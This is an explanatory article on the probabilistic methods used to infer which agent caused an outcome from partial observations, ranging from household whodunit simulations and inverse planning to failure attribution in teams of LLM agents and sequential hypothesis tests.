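# Who Did It? Inferring Which Agent Caused an Outcome from Partial Records of Actions and Observations

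## The question and its terms

Inferring who caused an outcome means using an incomplete record of several agents' actions to identify which agent was responsible for a particular change. Psychologists study how people do this in daily life, often from clues someone left behind. Computer scientists build programs that try to do the same. Since 2025, many of them have worked on a newer version, in which a team of AI agents fails at a task and its developers want to know which agent's mistake caused the failure. In every version, the observer has seen only part of what happened, so a sensible answer gives the probability that each agent was responsible rather than just naming one.

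### The laundry case

Two agents, A and B, move about a house. A picks up clothes from the bed, opens the laundry machine, drops the clothes in, closes the machine and switches it on. B opens the closet, picks up clothes there, closes the closet, opens the laundry machine, drops the clothes in and closes it, but never touches the switch. An observer sees each agent carrying clothes at the beginning and then sees nothing more. Later the machine is running, and the question is which agent turned it on.

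The case is the hardest of the five scenarios in *MARPLE* (2024), by Jin, Huang and colleagues, a set of household whodunits for computers and people to solve. Both agents open the machine, fill it and close it. The only action that shows which agent did it comes at the end, on average 51.3 time steps after the start.

An *agent* is a person, program or robot that chooses actions; A and B are the suspects. The *observer* is the person or program that makes the inference. The *state* is the condition of the whole house at one moment, including where the agents stand, which doors are open and whether the machine is on. An *action* is one small move, such as a step forward or a press of the switch. An *observation* is the part of the state that somebody sees, hears or is told about. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. Policies are usually probabilistic,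 so an agent standing by the closet might open it nine times in ten and otherwise walk past it. The *world model* is the rule for how an action changes the state.

An agent's *trajectory* is its sequence of states, observations and actions. The *query state* is the outcome that the observer wants to trace to an agent, here "the laundry machine is on". The *inference horizon* is the number of steps between the last evidence seen and the query state. If the observer stops watching at step 10 and the machine starts at step 50, the horizon is 40.

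### The same case in symbols

These pieces fit a standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier ones. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker cannot see the state directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for choosing the best action in such problems from operations research into AI. In a whodunit, the agents have already acted, and an outside observer uses the same model to infer which actions they chose.

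Jin and colleagues write the process as a list of seven items, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T}, \Omega, \mathcal{O}, \gamma \rangle$, and add a policy for each agent.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the laundry case |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | the possible states | every arrangement of agents, clothes, doors and machine |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | the possible actions | turn, move forward, pick up, open, switch on |
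| $\mathcal{R}$ | the reward function: what an agent gains | getting the laundry done |
| $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ | the world model: the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | after "switch on", the machine runs |
| $\Omega$ | the possible observations | an agent beside the closet, the sound of a footstep |
| $\mathcal{O}(o \mid s)$ | the chance of observation $o$ in state $s$ | how likely a given sight or sound is when an agent is at the machine |
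| $\gamma$ | the discount factor: how much less a later reward counts | how much an agent minds waiting |
| $\pi^i(a \mid o)$ | the policy of agent $i$ | how likely A is to head for the machine with clothes in hand |

An agent's reward and discount factor explain why it has its policy. An observer who has learned the policy by watching the agent on earlier days doesn't need them, and Jin and colleagues take this approach.

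What the observer needs for each suspect is

$$P(s_T \mid \pi^i, o_{0:\tau}),$$

the probability that an agent with policy $\pi^i$ reaches the query state $s_T$, given the observations from step 0 up to step $\tau$. The horizon is $T - \tau$. When $\tau = T$ the observer has watched the hand on the switch and there is nothing left to infer. The expression applies to one suspect at a time, so the figures for A and B need not add up to one, and it takes a further step of calculation to turn them into odds between the two.

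Two simplifications are easy to miss in the notation. Jin and colleagues use the same symbol $o$ for the information an agent acts on and the evidence available to the observer, although a real observer may have seen far less than the agent did. They also choose each query state so that it occurs in only one agent's trajectory, which guarantees that exactly one agent is responsible and that the other could not have been.

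### Four questions in one

"Who did it?" can mean at least four things. In the laundry calculation, it means who physically performed the act, which is a matter of fact even when nobody saw it.

Whose act made the difference is a separate question. Suppose A pressed the switch, but the machine runs only when it is shut, and B shut it. Without B, the machine would have stayed silent. The usual test is whether the outcome would still have happened without the act. This works in simple cases but can fail when several agents contribute. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, give the example of a three-member committee where a policy needs two votes and gets three. Removing any single vote would not change the result, so by this test no member caused the policy to pass, which can't be right. Chockler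 and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out a remedy from 2004 that treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so that each voter for the winner bears less responsibility in an 11–0 election than in a 6–5 one.

Judging blame requires still more information. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) draws five considerations from social psychology: whether the agent meant to do the act, acted freely, knew or should have known what would follow, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. In one of the paper's stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks that building anyway. The soldier, who also knows, carries out the order, and the strike injures the workers. The soldier performed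 the act, and it would not have happened without the general's order. But blame depends mostly on who knew what and who was free to choose otherwise, which even a perfect film of the shelling would not show. Chockler and Halpern account for part of this mathematically by defining an agent's degree of blame as its expected responsibility, given what it knew.

Another question is who is likely to do it next. Somebody who has done the laundry every evening for a year will probably do it tomorrow evening, no matter who pressed the switch tonight. People's answers to this question affect their answers to the other questions. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, found that whether people give someone more or less credit for an unexpected action depends on whether the action suggests that the person will perform well or badly in the future.

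*Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015), part of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, generally bars lawyers from using a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. Part (b) extends the ban to past crimes and other acts, though it allows them for other purposes, such as showing opportunity or identity. The laundry calculation looks rather bad by this standard, because it uses a policy learned from earlier days, which is a summary of habits, to decide what happened on one particular day. That is a reasonable way to estimate probabilities, especially since the calculation also uses what the observer saw that day. But an agent with strong habits can come out as the likely culprit on a day when it did nothing, and habits count for more when the observer saw less.

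### Evidence from before the event and from after it

In the laundry case, the observer's evidence covers the early steps but stops before the decisive moment. The task is *forecasting*, because the observer has to imagine how each agent would have carried on from there. It is still forecasting if the observer asks the question the next morning, after the outcome has occurred, since the term depends on where the evidence about behaviour ends.

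In *reconstruction*, the observer saw nobody act and works back from *physical traces*, the changes that behaviour left in the environment. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues showed people a house before and after somebody had taken a snack from the fridge, and asked which of two agents had been there. The clues included crumbs on the floor, doors left open and, in some versions, a recording of the footsteps. In their everyday example, crumbs outside a roommate's bedroom suggest that the roommate took food inside, but the sound of a dog chewing behind the door then points to the dog.

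*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, separates two things an observer must know to infer past actions from traces: how agents pursue their goals, and how their actions leave marks. Forecasting actions doesn't require the second. In the paper's task, the observer sees a single pile of cookie crumbs in a room and must infer which door someone entered by and which corner they were heading for. The model assumes that people take efficient routes instead of learning their policy from past behaviour. In some rooms the crumbs reveal the goal but leave the door uncertain, because efficient paths from two doors pass through the same spot. This ambiguity is characteristic of reconstruction, since many pasts can leave the same traces, whereas forecasts go wrong because many futures can follow from the same beginning.

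Identifying the agent responsible is only part of interpreting a trace. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024), a review, divides the task into detecting that an agent was present, working out what it did, and explaining why. A forecaster who can see both suspects can skip the first step.

Some problems fall between the two tasks. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), the observer sees one snapshot of two figures in a museum and must say which is the thief and which the guard, and which of four identical doors is the exit. The observer has to infer both where the figures came from and where they are going, because the snapshot shows neither. In some snapshots, the exit is obvious but it is hard to tell which figure is the thief.

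### When the actor is known and the cause is not

In a team of AI agents, several programs, each built on a large language model, take turns at a shared task. One might search the web, another write code and another check the result. The *log* is the record of their steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assume that exactly one agent acts at each step and that the log identifies it. The record format in *ASCon* (2026) also attaches an agent to every step. So the log usually shows who performed each act, which was the hard question in the house, but not which step made the task fail.

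*Failure attribution* is the task of finding which agent's action caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues look for the *decisive error*. A mistaken action in a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps following correctly. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that several steps in one run may pass this test. In that case, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

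Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through. Correcting the invented fact would have saved the task, so the rule of the earliest decisive error selects the agent that invented it. Chen and colleagues select the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. The facts in the log are the same under both rules, but the rules differ on whether a duty to catch a mistake counts for more than making it. Duty is one of the considerations that Yu and colleagues list under blame. A method designed for one rule can therefore score badly on a set of logs simply because the logs were labelled under the other.

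Naming the agent is enough in the house, but the same agent may act twenty times in a log, so a developer who wants to repair the team needs to know which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) treats naming the agent as the coarser test because a guess can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

### How anyone knows the right answer

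The kinds of evidence in the following sections differ most in where the correct answer comes from. In experiments with people and in simulated households, researchers produce the behaviour themselves, so they know who did it. They can also move the suspects closer together or hide a clue and see how the judgements change. This is the best evidence on what the inference needs and where it fails. It is weaker evidence about ordinary life, since the agents in Jin and colleagues' simulator walk the shortest route to each goal and never wander aimlessly.

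Logs labelled by experts contain failures that nobody staged, but the answer treated as correct is the experts' judgement. The three experts who labelled logs for Zhang and colleagues were each uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their annotations before they discussed the hard cases. High agreement with such labels means that a method reasons as the experts did, but the experts may have been wrong.

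Researchers can get around this by planting an error at a known place in a run, or by *replay*, which means running the agents again from a recorded step with something changed to see whether the outcome changes. Replay comes closest to testing directly whether a step made the difference. But language models do not give the same output every time, so a single rerun is weak evidence, and a planted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own. Cases from deployed systems have real consequences but often no agreed answer. They can show that the problem arises in practice and which records would have helped, but without a known culprit they cannot show how often a method is right.

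## How to calculate the probability that an agent did it

How strongly an observer should suspect an agent depends on how likely that agent was to be responsible before the evidence came in, and on how well the agent's behaviour would explain the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{agent}) \times P(\text{agent}).$$

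$P(\text{agent})$ is the *prior*, the agent's probability before the evidence. $P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{agent})$ is the *likelihood*, the chance of this evidence arising if that agent was responsible. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every suspect, then divides each product by the total of the products to get that suspect's *posterior*, so that the posteriors add up to one.

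Suppose A and B start out equally likely to have done it, and the evidence had a 20 percent chance of arising if A did it and a 5 percent chance if B did. The posterior probability that A did it is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. Only the four-to-one ratio of the likelihoods affects this answer, so it doesn't matter that both are small. The probability that B did it is 20 percent, not the 5 percent chance of the evidence arising if B did it.

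The hard part of the calculation is estimating the likelihood, because nobody has a table of how often A eventually switches on a laundry machine after picking up clothes from the bed. Researchers estimate it by assuming that agents pursue goals, simulating what each suspect would do, and counting how often the simulation produces the evidence.

### Planning in reverse

This approach grew out of work on a different problem, in which the observer knows who is acting and wants to know why. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, and runs back the other way. She may be behaving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. *Inverse planning* infers which goal would have produced her actions by reversing ordinary planning, which works out the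 actions that would achieve a given goal. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), by the same three researchers, had already proposed inverting a model of rational action.

In the 2009 model, an agent crosses a small maze to reach one of three marked goals. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs $\sqrt{2}$, so an efficient agent takes the shortest route. Real agents are less reliable, and the model allows for this by making good actions more probable without making them certain:

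$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, V_g(s,a)\big).$$

Here $V_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. In the maze, this is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks the best action. The agent moves at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost never makes a mistake when $\beta$ is high. If one step leads to a total cost of 5 and another to a total cost of 6, an agent with $\beta = 2$ takes the first about 88 percent of the time. This way of turning values into probabilities is a *softmax*, and the assumption that agents choose this way is often called Boltzmann rationality.

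For each goal, multiplying the probabilities of the observed steps gives the likelihood of the path, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal. In some of the mazes, a wall stands between the agent and goals A and B. Walking round the wall is efficient for both goals, so the early steps don't show which one the agent has, but one step towards A on the far side is enough to identify A. The routes an agent doesn't take are also evidence. If the wall has a gap and the agent walks round the wall anyway, goal B becomes less likely much sooner, because the gap would have been a shortcut to B.

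Computer scientists developed a similar idea called *plan recognition*. Most earlier programs needed a library of the plans an agent might follow. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with planning software. In this method, a goal explains the observed actions if at least one optimal plan for that goal contains them. The test is so strict that a single detour can rule out every goal, including the true one.

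Their next paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the strict test with probabilities. For each goal $G$, a planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$, and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. If $\Delta$ is the first cost minus the second, their equations give

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta \Delta)}.$$

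In the paper's example, an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals. After six steps, the shortest route to goal A that includes those steps is about 11.2 long, while the shortest that avoids them is about 8.1. For goal C the difference is only 0.8. The strict test would have rejected both goals, but with $\beta$ set to 1 for illustration, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C. With equal priors, C is then about seven and a half times as probable as A.

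A goal that forces an agent to do what the observer saw therefore scores higher than a goal that merely allows it. Likewise, crumbs in a hallway count more against a suspect who had to walk through it than against one who had three other ways to the kitchen. But the method is less accurate here because it compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. As Ramírez and Geffner point out, if four plans are equally good and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one in two, when one in four would be more accurate. Simulating an agent many times avoids this error, because each route turns up as often as the agent would take it.

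To infer which agent did it, the observer applies Bayes' rule as it would to infer a goal, but with the suspects in place of the possible goals. This requires a policy for each suspect. The observer can assume that suspects act efficiently, as in inverse planning, which works in a house it has never seen but leads it to misjudge agents with odd habits. A policy learned from records captures these habits, but Jin and colleagues found that their learned policies predicted actions less well in unfamiliar rooms.

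### Forecasting: run each suspect forward

In the laundry case, Jin and colleagues estimate each agent's chance of getting from the last evidence at step $\tau$ to the running machine at step $T$ as follows.

1. Train a neural network to predict an agent's next action from the current picture of the house. For each household task, the main experiments used 5,000 recorded trajectories, 500 in each of ten room layouts. The trained network is the agent's policy.
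2. Copy the state of the house at step $\tau$ into the simulator, with the suspect where the observer last saw it.
3. Draw an action from the policy and pass it to the simulator, which returns the next state and the next observation. Repeat until the machine is on or the clock reaches $T$. This is one *rollout*.
4. Run $m = 100$ rollouts and count the hits, meaning those in which the machine came on.
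5. Do the same for the other suspect.

The estimate for agent $i$ is its hit rate,

$$\hat{P}(s_T \mid \pi^i, o_{0:\tau}) = \frac{\text{number of rollouts that reach } s_T}{m}.$$

Jin and colleagues call the method Monte Carlo tree search, but the procedure they print is simpler. It draws independent rollouts and counts the results, without building a tree of alternatives.

The formula also conditions on everything observed from step 0 to step $\tau$, but the vision-only version uses only the picture at step $\tau$. What an agent did at step 3 therefore affects the forecast only if it left something visible at step $\tau$. This matters little in the main experiments, because each agent always carries out the same task and the observer doesn't need to infer intentions. In a further experiment, agents sometimes did each other's tasks, so the earlier steps would help to show which task an agent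 had chosen that day.

Baker and colleagues give the formula that puts this information to use:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{g} P(\text{future} \mid g)\, P(g \mid \text{past}).$$

The observer makes a separate forecast for each goal, then weights each forecast by the goal's probability given the actions so far. Suppose A does the laundry on 60 percent of days and feeds the dog on the rest. If 40 percent of the laundry rollouts and none of the dog rollouts reach a state where the machine is running, A's hit rate before any actions are seen is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If A's first few steps raise the probability of laundry to 0.95, the hit rate rises to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

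The method accounts for sounds by applying Bayes' rule again, this time to actions. Suppose the policy gives A a 50 percent chance of stepping forward, 20 percent of turning and 30 percent of opening the machine, and the observer hears a footstep. In the simulator, turning and walking make the same sound but opening the machine makes a different one, so the footstep rules out opening the machine. The probability of stepping forward rises to 71 percent and that of turning to 29 percent. Jin and colleagues apply this correction only to the first action of each rollout, so a long recording of footsteps would add less information than it could.

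A hit rate from 100 rollouts is also only an estimate. If the true rate is 0.20, the typical error is about 0.04, which hardly matters. But if the true rates are 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B, B would score more hits than A by chance in about 18 percent of repetitions, and the two would tie in another 21 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and one trial already took an hour and a half on a graphics processor.

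### From hit rates to a probability

The last step turns two hit rates into odds between the suspects. With equal priors, Bayes' rule would divide A's hit rate by the sum of the two. Jin and colleagues use a softmax instead. Writing $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the hit rates,

$$P(A) = \frac{\exp(\eta h_A)}{\exp(\eta h_A) + \exp(\eta h_B)}, \qquad \eta = 5.$$

The two rules can give very different answers. The hit rates below are illustrative, and the scores are calculated with the two formulas, not reported by Jin and colleagues.

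| Hit rate of A | Hit rate of B | Bayes' rule: probability of A | Softmax: probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |

The softmax depends on the difference between the hit rates, whereas Bayes' rule depends on their ratio. A gets a softmax score of 0.8 when its hit rate exceeds B's by $\ln 4 / 5$, or about 0.28. If A reaches the query state in fewer than about 28 percent of rollouts, its score stays below 0.8 even if B never reaches it. The softmax is less confident than Bayes' rule when both hit rates are below 0.2 and more confident when both are above 0.2. Hits become rare when the horizon is long, so the softmax scores move towards one half even when one suspect remains twice as likely as the other.

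Both rules favour whichever agent has the higher hit rate, so they pick the same suspect and only the stated confidence differs. This affects how to read the results, because Jin and colleagues define accuracy as the probability of choosing the correct agent and ask how early each method reaches 0.8. If their accuracy is the softmax score itself, part of the method's apparent need for more evidence comes from the conversion rather than from poor simulation.

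The paper justifies the softmax by Boltzmann rationality, citing *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe. But inverse planning uses the softmax to model an agent choosing among actions, and the argument doesn't carry over because nobody chooses among the suspects. So $\eta = 5$ is best read as a setting that controls how strongly the scores favor the suspect with the highest hit rate. Applying the softmax to the logarithms of the hit rates, with $\eta = 1$, would give exactly Bayes' rule with equal priors.

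The softmax does have the practical advantage of not treating two hits against none as proof, as Bayes' rule does with raw hit rates. An agent with a true hit rate of 1 percent scores no hits in 100 rollouts about 37 percent of the time, so a zero shouldn't rule anyone out. A common statistical remedy is to add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each suspect's count. Two hits against none then become three against one, and A's probability is 0.75. This keeps the ratio of hit rates that Bayes' rule needs, without ruling out a suspect who scored no hits by chance.

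### Reconstruction: keep the simulations that match

In reconstruction, the simulation has to produce the traces as well as the behaviour. In the snack experiment by Wu and colleagues, the model simulates each suspect walking to the fridge and back, and the sounds and visible changes the trip would cause. It keeps the simulated trips that match the real evidence and discards the rest. This is *rejection sampling*, and the share of trips it keeps estimates the likelihood. Wu and colleagues give both suspects the same prior and divide each likelihood by the total, as Bayes' rule requires, with no softmax over suspects.

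In one scenario, the trip to the fridge left no visible evidence, but an audio recording captured sixteen footsteps, the fridge opening and closing, and sixteen footsteps back. Someone who started near the fridge and walked efficiently would take far fewer steps, so the recording is evidence that the suspect who started farther away made the trip.

We can combine several clues by counting only the simulated trips that reproduce all of them. Suppose 90 of A's 1,000 simulated trips leave crumbs in the right place, and 30 of B's 1,000 do. Based on the crumbs alone, the probability that A did it is 0.75. If 60 of A's 90 trips also match the footsteps but only 3 of B's 30 do, that probability rises to 0.95. Each added clue rules out some of each suspect's trips, and the probability rises for the suspect who loses the smaller share.

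Lopez-Brau and colleagues write out the likelihood of a trace as a sum over all the paths that could have left it. With an agent in place of their door and goal, it reads

$$P(\text{trace} \mid \text{agent}) = \sum_{\text{paths } t} P(\text{trace} \mid t)\, P(t \mid \text{agent}).$$

*Who Did It?* assumes that a walker is equally likely to drop crumbs at any point, so a path of length $|t|$ that crosses the crumbs' location has a $1/|t|$ chance of leaving them there, and any other path has none. A longer path that crosses the location therefore counts for less. Suppose A crosses it on 90 percent of trips, each 20 steps long, and B crosses it on 30 percent of trips, each 10 steps long. The likelihoods are 0.045 and 0.030, so with equal priors the probability that A dropped the crumbs is 0.60. Ignoring path length would give 0.75.

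Rejection sampling is simple, but it discards most of its simulations because most simulated paths never cross the spot in question. Lopez-Brau and colleagues drew a million paths for each scene in a room of 49 squares, or over 300,000 for each of three possible goals. In a harder task, the observer sees half-finished stacks of letter blocks and has to infer what somebody was spelling. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* reports that sometimes none of 1,000 simulations matched. Forecasting has the same weakness, since a rollout in which the machine never switches on adds only to the total count.

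The remedy in that paper comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera to avoid following rays that never reach it. The method starts from the observed state and works forwards to a possible goal and backwards to a possible starting point, so every path it samples passes through the observed state. When working backwards, it samples steps that an agent would plausibly have taken more often, then adjusts the weight of each path to correct for this.

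Ten such samples were often enough. The paper measures error by comparing each estimate with the answer the method reached after 1,000 samples, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. In a simple room with an unknown starting point, the error was 0.05, compared with 0.16 for ten rejection samples. With the letter blocks, it was 0.36 compared with 0.99, a large improvement but still a poor estimate.

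An observer who can see actions but not who is performing them, as with a blurred figure on a security camera, can calculate each suspect's probability without wasting any samples. The observer gives each suspect a weight, multiplies it by the probability that the suspect's policy assigns to each action, and divides the result by the total across suspects. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the figure's three actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 under A's policy and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 under B's. The products are 0.648 and 0.120, so A's probability is 0.84. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of updating to infer the goal of a person whom a robot is helping. A language model provides another factor, the probability that the person would have phrased a request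 in a particular way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn observers who took part in the events not to treat their own actions as evidence. A robot that has stood still so far might infer from its own stillness that the person wants something that requires no help. To avoid this, they leave the probability of the robot's own actions out of the product. Similarly, a housemate who shut the laundry machine shouldn't count the closed door as evidence about A or B.

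All of these methods need a probability for every action, which is hard to get outside a small grid. *MMToM-QA*, by Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024; a different group from the creators of the laundry case), uses a language model trained on records of human activity to get these probabilities for household videos. The model estimates how likely an action would be if the person had a certain goal and certain beliefs, and the method then uses Bayes' rule to compare the explanations. This extends inverse planning to richer settings, but any bias in the language model's estimates carries over to the answer.

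### Unequal priors, a third suspect and "none of them"

Equal priors suit the experiments because the researchers made each agent equally likely to be responsible before any evidence was seen. In the study by Wu and colleagues, knowing which agent was which gave no hint about who had taken the snack. In other settings, an observer may have reason to use unequal priors. If A is at home on one day in five and B on the other four, the priors are 0.2 and 0.8. If the likelihoods are 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, the evidence favours A by four to one, but multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.04 for both, so each suspect has a probability of 0.5.

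The prior should include only information that the likelihood doesn't already reflect. If an observer learns A's policy from a year of records, the likelihood already reflects how often A does laundry, so raising A's prior because "A usually does the laundry" would count the same habit twice.

With any number of suspects, the general formula is

$$P(i \mid e) = \frac{L_i\, p_i}{\sum_j L_j\, p_j},$$

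where $L_i$ is the likelihood of the evidence $e$ for suspect $i$ and $p_i$ is that suspect's prior. Add a third suspect, C, with a likelihood of 0.15, and give all three the same prior. A falls from 0.80 to 0.50, B gets 0.125 and C gets 0.375. A is still four times as likely as B.

The softmax handles extra suspects badly. If C's hit rate is zero, Bayes' rule gives C a probability of zero and leaves A at 0.80. Extending the softmax to three suspects gives C a score of 0.20 and lowers A from 0.68 to 0.54. Each further suspect who never reaches the query state would lower A's score again. Jin and colleagues compare only two agents, so the problem doesn't arise in their tests, but it would in a house with ten residents.

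The observer can include "none of them" as another hypothesis, with its own prior and likelihood. Suppose a visitor might have started the machine, and the observer gives this a prior of 0.10 and a likelihood of 0.10, splitting the remaining prior equally between A and B. If the likelihoods for A and B are 0.20 and 0.05, A's probability is 0.73 and the visitor's is 0.08. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, A's probability drops to 0.38 and the visitor becomes the most probable explanation at 0.43. Without the visitor, only the ratio of A's likelihood to B's would affect the result, so the observer wouldn't notice that neither suspect explains the evidence well. However, the likelihood for "somebody else" is usually a guess, because the observer has no policy to simulate.

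### One culprit, a known world and steady habits

Dividing one hit rate by the sum of both treats the suspects as if only one of them had been in the house. If both were there and acted independently, then learning that exactly one of them started the machine also reveals that the other did not. The odds of A to B become

$$h_A(1 - h_B) : h_B(1 - h_A).$$

With hit rates of 0.20 and 0.05, this raises A's probability only from 0.80 to 0.83. With rates of 0.90 and 0.60, A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.86, because A would rarely have failed to start the machine. So the simple formula is a good approximation only when hits are rare.

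An observer can also treat the number of agents as unknown. Lopez-Brau and colleagues do so for a room with two piles of crumbs. Their model uses Bayes' rule to compare the hypothesis that one agent took a path crossing both piles with the hypothesis that two agents each took a path that accounts for one pile. They give the two hypotheses equal priors, but note that outside the laboratory the prior should reflect how often people share such a room.

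The observer's world model also has to be right. Jin and colleagues run their rollouts in the same simulator that produced the events, so their observer makes no mistakes about how the house works. If an observer wrongly believed that the laundry machine starts as soon as somebody shuts it, every rollout in which B puts in the clothes and closes the machine would count as a hit. The difference between the suspects would then disappear, however well the observer knew their habits. Their procedure also stops each rollout at the true time $T$, but somebody who finds the machine running in the morning knows only the latest time it could have started, and has to continue the rollouts until then.

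Finally, the forecast assumes that agents keep behaving as they did before. Baker and colleagues tested a version of inverse planning in which the agent may change its goal after any action. If the chance of a change is zero, early and late actions count equally, and if it is close to one, only the latest action counts. In their first experiment, the version that best matched people's judgements used a chance of 0.25 per action, which leaves only about a 32 percent probability that the goal stays the same over four actions. If agents changed goals that often, seeing A pick up clothes from the bed would tell the observer little about who pressed the switch fifty steps later.

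## Why long horizons, similar agents and missing observations limit the answer

An observer who knows both agents' policies exactly, understands how the house works and calculates correctly can still end up near even odds. The agents may behave too much alike, the evidence may stop too long before the outcome, or the decisive step may have left no record. Better calculation doesn't fix these problems, but it can show how large they are and sometimes which extra observation would solve them.

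### How fast evidence builds up

Consider again the blurred figure on a security camera, where the observer sees each action but not who performs it. Each action multiplies the odds of A to B by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an action $a$ adds

$$\ln \frac{\pi^A(a \mid o)}{\pi^B(a \mid o)}$$

to the logarithm of the odds. This quantity is the *log-likelihood ratio*. It is positive for an action more typical of A, negative for one more typical of B, and zero for one that both agents are equally likely to take.

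Suppose the figure walks through a series of junctions, where A turns left 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. Each left turn multiplies the odds of A by 7/3, and each right turn divides them by 7/3. If the figure is A, left turns outnumber right turns by 0.4 per junction on average, so the log odds rise by 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34, per step. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two policies:

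$$D(\pi^A \,\|\, \pi^B) = \sum_a \pi^A(a) \ln \frac{\pi^A(a)}{\pi^B(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. The general formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback Leibler information* uses an integral instead of the sum, so it also covers continuous evidence such as walking speed.

An observer who starts from even odds needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 percent confident, so the log-odds must rise by ln 19, or about 2.94. At 0.34 per step, that takes about 9 steps. If A instead turns left 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent, the rate falls to 0.02 and the observer needs about 147 steps. Cutting the difference between the agents to a quarter makes the observer watch about 17 times as long, because each turn is weaker evidence and the surplus of left turns over right turns also grows more slowly.

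These are averages, and short records vary a lot. After nine turns by the 70 percent agent, the observer has reached 95 percent confidence in A only about 46 percent of the time. About 10 percent of the time, the nine turns make B look more likely.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, handled this variation by not fixing the number of observations in advance. The observer keeps adding log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses an upper threshold, which means A, or a lower one, which means B. Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, give Wald's formula for the average number of steps. With a 5 percent chance of error either way, the formula gives about 8 steps for the easy pair and 132 for the hard one. These averages are slightly below 9 and 147 because one run in twenty stops at the wrong suspect, where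 the total has the opposite sign.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average. Cleverer analysis of the same actions therefore can't identify the agent sooner, on average, without more errors. A faster answer requires agents who differ more or a richer record of what they do.

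How quickly evidence accumulates also depends on which agent is acting. Suppose A touches a switch on one step in ten and B never does. If the agent is A, a single touch identifies it, and the first touch comes after ten steps on average. If the agent is B, the only evidence is the absence of touches, and each step without one adds ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of B. It takes 28 such steps to reach 95 percent confidence in B.

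If the agents' policies are identical, every likelihood ratio is one, so the posterior stays at the prior however long the observer watches. The agents must also start from the same position, because two people with the same habits can leave different evidence if one sleeps upstairs and the other downstairs.

Darwin and Kiefer study the harder case in which behaviour depends on a hidden state, such as the errand an agent has in mind. In a household version of one of their examples, A starts the evening in the kitchen three times in four and B one time in two, and anyone who starts there behaves the same way afterwards. Seeing the figure start in the kitchen raises the odds of A from even to 3 to 2, and later observations never change them. On half of B's evenings, the odds therefore favour A permanently.

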